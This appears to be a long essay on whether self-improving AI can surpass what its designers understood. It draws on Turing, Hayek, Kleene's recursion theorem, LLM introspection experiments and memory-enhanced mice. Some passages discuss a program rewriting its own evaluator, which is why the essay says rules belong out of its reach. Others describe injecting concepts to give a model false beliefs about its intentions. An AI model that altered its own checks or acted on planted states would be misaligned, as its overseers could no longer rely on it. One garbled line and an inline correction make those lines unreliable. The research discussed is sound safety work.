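# Designing a better mind from incomplete self-understanding, and whether a self-improving machine escapes the limit

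## The argument and the points where it could fail

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system helps to make a better version of itself, and that version is better at making the next. If the process works, people need only build the first machine in the series. But those people understand their own minds only in part, and perhaps that is enough to spoil the whole series. They will leave out of the first machine whatever they did not know about themselves, and the machine, when it redesigns itself, will go on leaving it out. This is the argument from incomplete self-understanding. Step by step, it runs:

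1. People who design a mind understand their own minds incompletely.
2. A design contains only what its designers understood well enough to specify.
3. What the design lacks, the machine lacks.
4. A machine that redesigns itself uses abilities and standards that came from the design.
5. So its successors lack the same things, however often the machine repeats the process.

An omission, as used here, is anything missing from a design because the designers did not know of it or could not state it. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that designers make omissions. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) points out that human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that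 no mind could explain itself in full, which would mean that designers will always make omissions. The second premise and the conclusion both have problems.

### From Lovelace to Good

Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known early version of this argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (text from the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology).

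Later writers tend to quote that line alone, which makes her sound stricter than she was. In the note just before it, she allowed that the engine could find results no person had found, provided people knew the series of operations. Her example was the Moon. Astronomers had published values for about 295 coefficients that describe disturbances in its motion, but they agreed exactly on only 101 and disagreed about whether 14 were positive or negative. She thought the engine would eliminate such calculation errors. Her limit applied only to methods. In 1887 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce added a complaint about goals, writing that a reasoning machine "cannot find its own problems". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on misleading language about computers, sets his remark beside Lovelace's.

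Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies to Lovelace. One was that machines surprised him all the time, because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do. People who deny this, he thought, imagine that a mind which learns a fact sees all the fact's consequences at once. His other reply was a proposal. Instead of writing a program that imitates an adult mind, write one that imitates a child's, and educate it. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". (The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby soon made a related reply to the claim that a machine can do no more than its designer.)

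The proposal about teaching weakens the argument more than the remark about surprise does. Lovelace had already granted that a machine may work out consequences its makers had not, but she had not considered a machine whose method nobody wrote down.

Fifteen years later the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), assumed that machines could pass the limit. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

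Good knew that the first machine was the hard part. He opened the same paper by admitting that the machine's designers need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He then qualified this by saying that they might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because an artificial neural network would "largely take care of it" if they chose its settings correctly and let it learn from experience. He declined to guess about the later machines.

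Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. A machine with even one serious omission does not meet that definition, so the explosion no longer follows by definition. An explosion might still happen, since a machine could be excellent at designing machines while lacking something else that people have. Its successors could then grow very capable and still lack it, which is roughly what the argument from incomplete self-understanding predicts.

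### Four things a design can leave out

Whether the gap persists depends on what is missing.

The design may lack knowledge that the machine can later acquire. A designer who knows no chemistry can build a machine that learns chemistry by reading textbooks or running experiments. In this case, the premise that the machine lacks what the design lacks is true only when the machine starts running.

What a mind doesn't understand about itself may be a skill. People recognise faces and follow conversations without being able to state how, so nobody could write these skills down as rules. But practice against a reliable check can produce a skill without any rules, so the argument probably fails where such a check exists. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that language models trained on their own output improve where a computer can check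 the answers, as in programming and mathematics, and get worse where it cannot.

The argument looks strongest when applied to the machine's standard of success. A machine finds out that it lacks a fact or a skill by failing at something, and the standard determines what counts as failing. Suppose the designers care about honesty but write a standard that measures only whether users come back. A dishonest machine that users keep coming back to would meet that standard, so it would have no reason to look for a flaw. Yampolskiy reports a version of this worry from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who notes that no higher part of the system judges the top structures, which determine how everything below them works.

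Last, the design may lack an accurate self-model, a representation of how the system works. Yampolskiy argues that such a model can never be complete. A system that simulates itself exactly needs all of its memory for the simulation and has none left to record the result. Any extra memory it gets becomes part of the system, so it has to model that too. He adds that the system may become harder to understand as it grows, so a machine that can analyse itself at first could lose that ability by improving.

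Even if all of this is true, it may not stop self-improvement. Turing's experimenter does not need a complete account of the child machine. He changes something, teaches the new version, and sees whether it learns better than the old one. An incomplete self-model is a much bigger problem for a machine that must predict the effects of a change before making it. A machine that relies on trials does not need to predict those effects, but it will miss any that the trials do not measure.

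### Propose, evaluate, keep or discard

Improvement by trial is a loop of three steps. Something proposes a change, an evaluator such as a test, a judge or a rule assesses the changed version, and the system keeps or discards the change. Turing described this loop when he compared changes in his child machine to mutation and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can think of a change to fix it.

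Turing also gave a minimal example of the loop in an arithmetic puzzle: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can propose numbers at random, check each one, and discard the failures until it finds 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The person who wrote the check had to specify what counts as a solution but didn't need to know the solution, because the loop could find it.

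The argument therefore depends on the check. Chen and colleagues include it in their definition of self-improvement, which requires a system to take part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) observe that generative models have made it extremely easy to produce proposals, so the difficulty now lies in deciding which ones to keep.

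A program can lose a feature that the evaluator does not measure. Suppose a program sorts lists of names, and the evaluator scores each new version on whether the order is right and how long the sorting takes. The first version also prints a clear warning when a list contains a corrupted entry. No test list contains a corrupted entry, and the code for the warning takes no measurable time, so a version with a broken warning gets the same score as one with a working warning, and the evaluator keeps either. If each accepted change has a 5% chance of breaking the warning, the chance that it has never broken is 0.95²⁰, about 36%, after 20 changes and about 8% after 50. A change might repair a broken warning by accident, but if that happens once in a thousand changes, then in the long run only about one version in fifty has a warning that works.

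The evaluator neither rewards nor penalises the warning, so accidental changes can remove it. If the warning slowed the program down, the evaluator would favour versions without it. If the sorting depended on the same lines of code, the warning would survive, but only because the sorting affects the score. The conclusion that successors *lack* whatever the standard omits is therefore a little too strong. They may have it, but only by luck or because it is tied to something that raises the score. Yampolskiy worries that the same drift could also add faults, since bugs that are harmless at first are hard to detect and may accumulate over generations until they impair the system's judgment of its own successors.

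The machine might also try to repair its evaluator. Chen and colleagues draw the field's main dividing line here, between systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator and systems that also change their own criteria, with no fixed reference. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the first kind. The second kind needs some way to judge whether the new criteria are better than the old, and if it uses the old criteria to judge, it will miss whatever they leave out.

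There is also a limit on how much an evaluator can convey. Turing noted that if a teacher has no other means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. So *n* pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most *n* bits, enough to pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. A thousand verdicts can convey only as much as about 125 characters of plain text, which is very little for telling a machine what people want. Turing concluded that the teacher would need other channels, such as a language.

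### Building without understanding

*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives an objection to the premise that a design contains only what its designers could specify. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, and AI companies train their systems by gradient descent, which does not require anyone to understand intelligence either.

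Gradient descent adjusts the many numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. A computer measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which small change to each number would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats. For a language model, as Zenil and colleagues explain, the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word or word fragment that came next in the text. No one writes grammar into the model, and it acquires whatever grammar it has because grammar helps to predict text.

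This seems to me-free of doubt: it refutes the second premise as it stands.

[Correction: the line above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

Gradient descent refutes the second premise as it stands. The premise assumes that anything intricate in the machine was first in somebody's plan. This resembles the theologian William Paley's inference, which *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts, that anything as intricate as a watch must have had a maker.

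A defender of the argument can make a narrower claim, that people still choose the examples and the measure of error, which determine what the training rewards. Zenil and colleagues give the extreme case of a successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output. Perfect training then returns the predecessor's own pattern of output, and nothing in the procedure defines what would make the successor better. Natural selection shows that abilities can arise without understanding, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim, because it had no designer whose wishes it could fail to meet. The premise might therefore be revised to say that a process reliably builds an ability only if its examples or its evaluator distinguish having the ability from lacking it. This version no longer requires designers to understand most of the skills they build, but it still requires a standard of success.

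### What would have to come from outside

Yampolskiy sketches a proof that the conclusion must hold. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, it was able to solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. The mistake is to treat "cannot do it now" as "cannot do it after any change". By the same reasoning, nobody who cannot read could ever learn to.

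Information theory offers a better version. Zenil and colleagues use a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which applies when one thing influences a second and the second influences a third, with no other route from first to third:

X → Y → Z implies I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) measures how much Y reveals about X. Let X be some fact about human minds that the designers missed, Y the design, and Z a successor. If the successor depends on X only through the design, it cannot reveal more about X than the design did. If the design reveals nothing about X, no successor will either, however long the series.

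The proof is sound, but it depends on the word "only". A machine that reads what people write, or watches what they do, has another source of information about X, so the inequality no longer limits it to what was in the design. Even without such a source, Zenil and colleagues stress that the theorem limits how much information is available but doesn't determine how much of it a finite system manages to use. A sealed loop can still make explicit what was implicit in its design, as the puzzle program did with 81.

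Zenil and colleagues also distinguish working without people from working without correction. A machine could run its own laboratory without people and still use measurements to correct its errors. But if one family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgments, rising scores may mean only that the models' proposals better match their own judgments. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a preprint on self-improving systems, therefore asks for two numbers from any result in the field, one for what the system amplified and one for what it imported. So for each self-improving machine, we need to know what enters the loop from outside the design and whether that includes what the designers left out.

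## How completely a mind can know itself

Hayek tried to prove in the last chapter of *The Sensory Order* (1952) that no mind can fully explain itself. The book is a theory of how nerve impulses give rise to the world as we experience it. If his proof holds, it also limits any machine that redesigns itself by studying itself.

### Hayek's counting argument

In Hayek's account, explaining something means building a model of it in the brain, and the brain builds models by classifying. He argues that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies. No brain is more complex than itself, so no brain can fully explain its own operations.

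Hayek thought we could explain the mind, but only in the way most people can explain a clock. They know how clockwork turns the hands at a steady speed, though they can't tell from this exactly where the hands of a particular clock will be at a given moment. Hayek called this an "explanation of the principle". We can usually add detail to a model of a clock until it gives whatever prediction we want, but he thought the principle is all we can ever have for the mind.

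Hayek's proof works by counting. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the brain classifies it. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no headings, such as whether the object is red or whether it is round. An apparatus that responds differently to every combination of answers needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 responses. Hayek takes the number of responses as the apparatus's complexity, so the apparatus is much more complex than the object, whose complexity is 10.

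But he has counted settings for one and switches for the other. A row of ten switches has 1,024 possible settings, so it can record the state of any object with up to 1,024 possible states, including another row of ten switches. The two are equal if we count settings for both or switches for both.

Hayek also had a better version of the argument, about classifying classifiers. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible apparatuses that sort those 1,024 kinds of object into two bins, and an apparatus with only 1,024 responses can't respond differently to each of them. So no apparatus can tell apart all the possible apparatuses of its own kind. This is true, but it doesn't show that a mind can't explain itself, because that only requires describing one mind.

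He makes the same slip in his example of a calculating machine that can show no number above 999,999,999. He points out that 500,000,000 different additions give that one result, so the machine can perform far more calculations than it can count. It can perform about 250,000,000,000,000,000 additions of two numbers. That total is too big for the display, but a description can be short even when it covers an enormous number of cases. The total has only eighteen digits, and a clerk could work it out in parts on the same machine and write the parts side by side.

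The clerk's notepad is a problem for Hayek too, because his argument concerns a single brain that has to hold the whole explanation, whereas people explain things with paper, instruments and colleagues. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, reads him as believing that culture and shared tools let people know far more together than any one mind could. This is probably true of neuroscience as well.

Hayek used the argument in a dispute about social science. Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, traces it to a 1943 essay against people who wanted to study human action in purely physical terms, without words such as "purpose". To answer them, Hayek only needed to show that we can't translate all our talk of minds into talk of nerves.

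Hayek was much less pessimistic about machines. He wrote that a brain more complex than ours might explain ours, although not itself. He also thought that people who knew only the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. He saw no contradiction in this, since people already built calculating machines to solve problems that nobody had solved. So even if Hayek's limit held, it would support only the premise that designers understand themselves incompletely. He rejected the inference that a machine they build must therefore be incomplete.

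### A program that contains its own description

Hayek had another objection to complete self-knowledge, and it looks harder to answer. A full account of how the mind represents the world would have to include a representation of that representation, then a representation of that, and so on for ever. Any complete self-description seems to face the same regress. Yet some short programs contain one. The trick also works in English:

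> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this will write out exactly the instruction they started with. The words in quotation marks do not contain the whole instruction, so there is no regress. The reader uses them twice, once as a command and once as text to copy.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a version in the programming language Python. Slightly shortened, it is:

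```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half stores text under the name *s*. The second half inserts *s* into itself and prints the result. During the insertion, Python replaces `%r` with the stored text in quotation marks and turns `%%` into a single `%`. The output is the line above, character for character.

A program can also do something with its description besides printing it. This one measures it:

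```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

It prints 51, which is the number of characters in the program.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is possible for any computation at all. Write φₑ for the function that the program with text *e* computes. Kleene's second recursion theorem is that for every computable *f* there is a program *e* with

φₑ(x) = f(e, x)

for every input *x*. In other words, whatever you would like a program to do with its own full text, some program does it.

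The proof takes a few lines. Let S(p, a) be the text of the program you get by taking a program *p* with two inputs and fixing the first input at *a*. Now let *p* be the program that, given *u* and *x*, computes f(S(u, u), x). Feed *p* its own text by setting e = S(p, p). Then

φₑ(x) = φₚ(p, x) = f(S(p, p), x) = f(e, x)

As in the English sentence, *p* appears twice, once as the program that runs and once as the text it works on.

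A program of 41 characters can have a complete and correct description of itself. If explaining an object means having such a description, the program is a counterexample to Hayek's general claim. It also avoids part of Yampolskiy's argument against complete self-models, because it describes only its text, which doesn't change while it runs, and not everything in its memory.

But Hayek wanted an explanation of a brain to predict what it would do in particular circumstances, and even a complete description does not guarantee that. Kleene's theorem implies that there is a program that uses its own text to simulate itself, in order to find the answer it will give, and then outputs that answer plus one. Any answer it gave would have to equal itself plus one, which is impossible, so it never answers. It simulates itself simulating itself without end, even though it has a perfect description of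 itself from the start.

A program can avoid this by simulating only a limited number of its own steps. Zhang and colleagues call such a program "introspection", a name they take from the mathematician Nigel Cutland. The program can find out what it would do with some other input, but it usually can't predict its own steps before it takes them, because simulating a step takes longer than taking it.

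A mind can have a complete description of itself without understanding what it does. The program that prints itself can't answer any questions about its own behavior, and a person can't answer such questions just by having a printout of their DNA. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Zhang and colleagues apply this to improvement. If some programs perform well enough to meet a standard and others don't, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it meets the standard. A particular program may still be easy to judge. For example, we can run the program above and see that it prints 51.

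### Von Neumann's critical size

The idea that self-description might matter for machines that build machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s he wondered why machines seemed to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring as complex as they are, and more complex ones over many generations. In passages that Zhang and colleagues quote from a 1966 volume by Arthur Burks, he proposed a "critical size" above which machines can build others at least as complex as themselves, and below which each machine builds something less complex. He did not know how to define complexity, and loosely described it as "the potentiality to do things".

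His solution has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a blueprint;
- a copier, which duplicates any blueprint without interpreting it;
- a controller, which tells the other parts when to act;
- a blueprint of the constructor, copier and controller together.

The controller has the copier make two duplicates of the blueprint. It gives one to the constructor, which follows it to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The original controller then attaches the other duplicate to the new machine and releases the machine, which can now repeat the process.

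This works like the self-printing program, with parts in place of characters. The machine uses the blueprint once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the blueprint does not have to contain a picture of itself. We can also add a part with some other function and include it in the blueprint. An accidental change to the blueprint for the constructor will probably make the offspring sterile, but if the change affects only the extra part, the offspring can still reproduce and will pass it on, so machines with useful changes can spread.

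Von Neumann's machines can become more complex without any of them understanding how it works. The copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it. The machines need accurate copying and an environment in which some changes do better than others. This counts against the view that a machine must understand itself before its descendants can surpass it.

### A threshold for self-improvement?

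Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement has a threshold like von Neumann's, and that this threshold is introspection. Their model is a program that reads its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the simulated run with an evaluator, and uses the score to write a successor. Such a program exists, by Kleene's theorem, if each part always finishes running.

They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts out with this structure. They also make a bolder claim, that below some critical level of self-modelling, errors pile up and performance stalls or falls, while above it each round brings real gains. The bolder claim would matter a great deal if true, but they do not prove it, and they say that the structure does not guarantee better performance.

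They do prove that a program of this kind can reach any other program by rewriting itself, with every version on the way still able to continue. But this doesn't show that self-improvement has no limit, because the evaluator in the proof accepts everything. The program runs through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, until it has stored the one it is supposed to become, and then it turns into that. The theorem therefore doesn't help anyone find a better program. A target only 300 bits long could take about 2³⁰⁰ steps, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

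They also prove a theorem in the other direction. If a finite program can work out and carry out any edit to any part of itself without being given its own text, it must contain a description of itself and some machinery to expand the description. One possible edit is to change nothing, and to write out the result of that edit, the program must produce its whole text. No finite text can contain a complete copy of itself plus something else, so the program must generate the copy, as the self-printing program does.

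But a program can improve without being able to make every possible edit. It can adjust one number in its own settings and keep the values that work best, without looking at the rest of its text. Ordinary software also doesn't need to generate its text from within, since it can open the file where the text is stored. Zhang and colleagues discuss this case, including an operator who feeds a model its own weights (the numbers set by training), and reply that such a system is not autonomous because it depends on outside help. That is a reasonable use of the word "autonomous", but a program that can read its source code from a file can improve just as much whether or not we call it autonomous.

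Their other exception is blind change. They place random mutation below the threshold, where von Neumann expected each generation to degenerate. I think this is a mistake in the analogy.

 In the same paper they describe how von Neumann's machines, which are above the threshold, evolve through random changes to their blueprints.

The rewriting theorem implies that if a program can reach any text by rewriting itself, no rule inside its text is safe, including the evaluator's code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any rule that must hold has to be stored where the program cannot write. The theorem shows only that a program could break a rule in its own text, not that a given program will, but the possibility is a good reason to keep the evaluator on a separate machine.

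Zhang and colleagues judge that no language model has yet been shown to cross the threshold. They give three reasons: models lack complete access to their own weights, each pass through the network has a fixed depth, and models' statements about themselves may only repeat their training text. They base this judgement on how the models work and don't derive it from Kleene's theorem. Whether models have any private knowledge of themselves has to be tested by experiment, and the experiments they review have given conflicting results. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on their knowledge of language and found no such advantage.

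### What people and models can report about themselves

People also have trouble knowing their own minds. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and instead offer a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would.

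Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the test was unfair, because the effect of position shows up only when you compare many shoppers, and each shopper had seen only their own choice. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but do much worse when asked afterwards for their reasons.

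Either way, a designer who relied on the shoppers' explanations would build a machine that judged stockings by their quality and ignored their position. Position influenced the shoppers without their knowing it, and leaving that influence out would make the machine a better judge of stockings.

Language models also give plausible but false accounts of how they work. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that they can misdescribe how they calculate. In the best-known case, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which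 is not what the researchers had found.

A model that gives a false account in one case may still be able to report its internal state accurately in others. To test this, Lindsey needed a state whose content he already knew. He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text about some concept, or in some style such as capital letters, and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. The difference is a pattern that represents the concept or style. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it detected one.

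Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* publicized the results in October 2025. When Lindsey injected a concept at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and named it about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept had affected anything they wrote, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. But Lindsey warns that the models usually failed, and that they may have invented the other details they gave, such as how the thought felt.

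In another experiment, he put a word the model had not chosen, such as "bread", into its answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity, it accepted the word as its own. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text, so anyone who can alter that state can give the model a false belief about what it intended.

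Later work on openly available models suggests where the ability comes from. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B. At one injection strength, the model detected 10.8% of them, with no false alarms. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed the internal pattern that drives refusals. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The model both detected and correctly named 24.1% of the injected concepts, up from 4.6%.

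How much a false alarm rate of 7.3% matters depends on how rare abnormal states are. If one state in a hundred were abnormal, a model with these rates would raise about eleven false alarms for every abnormal state it caught. The unaltered model would raise no false alarms but would miss almost nine in ten abnormal states.

The base model, before any further training, could not detect injected thoughts. It reported one about 40% of the time whether or not one was present. In a second family of models, for which every training stage is public, training on examples of good answers did not help. The ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The topic of the answers made little difference. Nobody was trying to teach the model to detect injected thoughts, so this is another ability that people built without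 specifying it. But if Macar and colleagues are right about refusals, training also gave the model a tendency to deny inner states, which hid this ability.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar pattern in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, its answers denied any injection, although its internal activity showed signs of detection that faded only in the last layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts they had injected, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. That is still far from reliable, since identifying one of nine equally likely concepts every time would take about 3.2 bits.

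Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, are more doubtful that models can identify what they have detected. In the large open models they tested, a model could often detect that something was wrong without being able to identify what, and would guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". This ability could help a machine detect that somebody has tampered with it, but it would not help much with redesign, which requires understanding how the machine does ordinary things such as adding 36 and 59.

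### Seeing oneself from outside

The writer Bill Benzon thinks the problem is more fundamental than unreliable reports. In *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea*, Benzon (2026) published a conversation with the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.6. He asked it whether people who expect recursive self-improvement imagine an AI seeing its own code from outside, as a programmer does. The chatbot called this "Gödel's problem restated in engineering terms", arguing that no system can be both the thing being analysed and the framework that analyses it without leaving something out.

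Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies only to formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. If such a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list, then its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

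Neither result prevents a system from describing itself, and Gödel's proof depends on the system's ability to do so. He gave every statement and proof a number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about the system's own proofs. Arithmetic can carry out much of his argument itself, although the chatbot said that Gödel could prove things about arithmetic because he stood outside it. Arithmetic can prove that if it is consistent, then Gödel's statement is unprovable, but it can't prove that it is consistent.

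That would be an obstacle for a machine that insisted on proving its successors' reasoning sound before it switched to them, and a related result, Löb's theorem, makes the obstacle worse. A machine that tests its successors and keeps the ones that do well doesn't need such a proof. Hayek sometimes mentioned Gödel, but Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, concludes that the connection between their ideas is an analogy or a metaphor.

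A better objection in the conversation is that a model could not make sense of its own weights. They are billions of numbers, without the names and structure that programmers put in source code to help readers. Having them with no way to interpret them is like having the self-printing program's text without knowing what it does. There are also too many weights to read at once. A model with 27 billion weights that could read 100,000 at a time would need 270,000 readings to get through them once, and would have to keep notes.

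Researchers worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without reading its weights from start to finish. They ran the model on chosen sums, recorded its internal activity, changed parts of that activity and watched what happened to the answer. This explained only one process, and the limit Hayek described applies to a mind explaining the whole of itself. The model's own account of how it adds was wrong, but a model that could use the same tools on a copy of itself could in principle discover the real method. It would be studying itself from outside, like a doctor reading a scan of her own brain.

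A machine can also damage a copy of itself, change it, or test it on a thousand inputs while the original keeps running. On a faster computer, a copy given the same inputs and random numbers could show what the original was about to do. This gets around a program's inability to run ahead of itself, unless the original sees the prediction and does something else.

A copy is much less useful as a judge, because it has the same standards and blind spots. Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that the better language models are at recognising their own writing, the more they favour it. A copy of one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would agree that the stockings on the right were the best. The shopper would learn more by rearranging the stockings and asking the copy to choose again.

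## Mice engineered to learn faster, and what else the change did

Biologists have already improved a brain they only partly understood. In 1999 Joe Tsien, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues at Princeton University gave mice extra copies of one gene, which made them remember things for longer. Two years later Wei and colleagues found that mice with this change also reacted more strongly to lasting pain.

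### The change and the tests

The gene carries the instructions for NR2B, part of the NMDA receptor, a channel in the surface of a nerve cell at a synapse, where the cell receives signals from another cell. The review *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes the receptor as a coincidence detector, because it opens only when the sending cell releases the chemical glutamate while the receiving cell is active enough to push out a magnesium ion that blocks the channel. Calcium then flows in and starts reactions that can strengthen the synapse. Cells that are active at the same time therefore become better connected, which is how many neuroscientists think brains store memories.

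In the forebrain, most of these receptors contain NR2B or a similar part called NR2A. NR2B lets more current through, but mice make less of it as they grow up. Tsien suspected that this was why adults learn less easily than the young. He told the journalist Leff (1999) that his team had wondered what would happen if the adult brain had more NR2B. They injected extra NR2B genes into mouse embryos, and the mice made extra NR2B in the forebrain after birth. The team called them Doogie mice, after a teenage doctor in a television series.

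As Flinn (2016), in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory*, explains, the current through the receptors was almost the same in both kinds of mice until they were ten days old. By day 18 it had fallen in ordinary mice but was still high in the engineered ones. The team then tested their memory:

- **Objects.** Mice sniff new objects more than familiar ones. A day after seeing an object, both groups still recognised it. After three days only the engineered mice did. The BBC reported that they remembered objects four to five times longer.
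- **Fear.** The researchers gave mice a shock in a particular cage while playing a tone. The engineered mice froze more than ordinary mice when they returned to the cage or heard the tone, even ten days later. When no more shocks came, they also lost the fear faster.
- **Places.** Mice had to find a platform hidden in cloudy water. The engineered mice were faster in the third and fourth sessions, but then the ordinary mice caught up. The change had made them learn faster without making them better in the end.

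Later experiments found that working memory improved too. In *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*, mice in a T-shaped maze had to remember which arm they had just visited and choose the other. After a one-minute delay, the engineered mice chose correctly 75.1% of the time and ordinary mice 55.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) made the same change in rats and also found better memory, as reported in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*.

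The 1999 study used only male mice. When other researchers tried to replicate it with both sexes, engineered males tended to learn the water maze faster than ordinary males, but engineered females tended to learn it more slowly than ordinary females. The engineered mice were no better than ordinary mice at recognising objects.

Later work also cast doubt on Tsien's explanation that NR2B helped because it kept the channel open for longer. In *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning*, researchers swapped the inner ends of NR2A and NR2B, the parts that lie inside the cell. Mice with NR2A's channel and NR2B's inner end had better memory, while mice with the reverse combination had worse memory. Tsien was right to choose NR2B, but how long the channel stays open seems to matter much less than he supposed.

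In the mice with worse memory, synapses strengthened more than usual but were less able to weaken. The researchers think that weakening unneeded connections removes noise from a memory. Anyone who had measured only how much the synapses strengthened would have wrongly concluded that the change had improved the mice's memory.

### Pain and bare cages

Wei and colleagues studied pain because the extra NR2B was also present in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insular cortex, two areas of the forebrain that are active in pain. According to the review *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain*, the engineered mice behaved like ordinary ones in tests of brief pain and differed only after an injury that caused inflammation.

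*Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes two such tests. The first used an injection of formalin, an irritant that hurts at once and then again for longer. The engineered mice reacted more strongly than ordinary mice in the last phase. The second used an injection of a substance that causes inflammation for days. One and three days after the injection, the engineered mice were more sensitive than ordinary mice to touch that would not normally hurt.

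Lasting pain seems to depend partly on the same strengthening of synapses as memory. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports that inflammation raises NR2B in the anterior cingulate cortex of normal animals, and that drugs that block NR2B reduce their pain. So by raising NR2B, the engineers had copied, in at least one part of the brain, a change that normally comes with injury.

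Greater sensitivity to pain is unlikely to explain the memory results. It could make a mouse freeze more later, but both groups froze equally during the shocks, and recognising an object involves no pain.

The sorting program described earlier lost its warning through accidental changes that its tests could not detect, but in the mice the intended change itself caused the side effect. Memory and lasting pain share a receptor, so the change that improved memory also increased lasting pain, which no memory test could have revealed. Flinn says the 1999 experiment was meant to show that genetic enhancement of intelligence and memory is possible in mammals, so this was not a mistake in the experiment. But anyone who took the memory scores as sufficient reason to make the same change in people would have made a serious omission.

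Living in bare cages was also a problem for the ordinary mice in the comparison. In *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function*, Tang, Wang and colleagues took ordinary mice and engineered mice from the tenth to twelfth generations, and let half of each group explore a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel for three hours a day over two weeks. The researchers rearranged these objects every two days.

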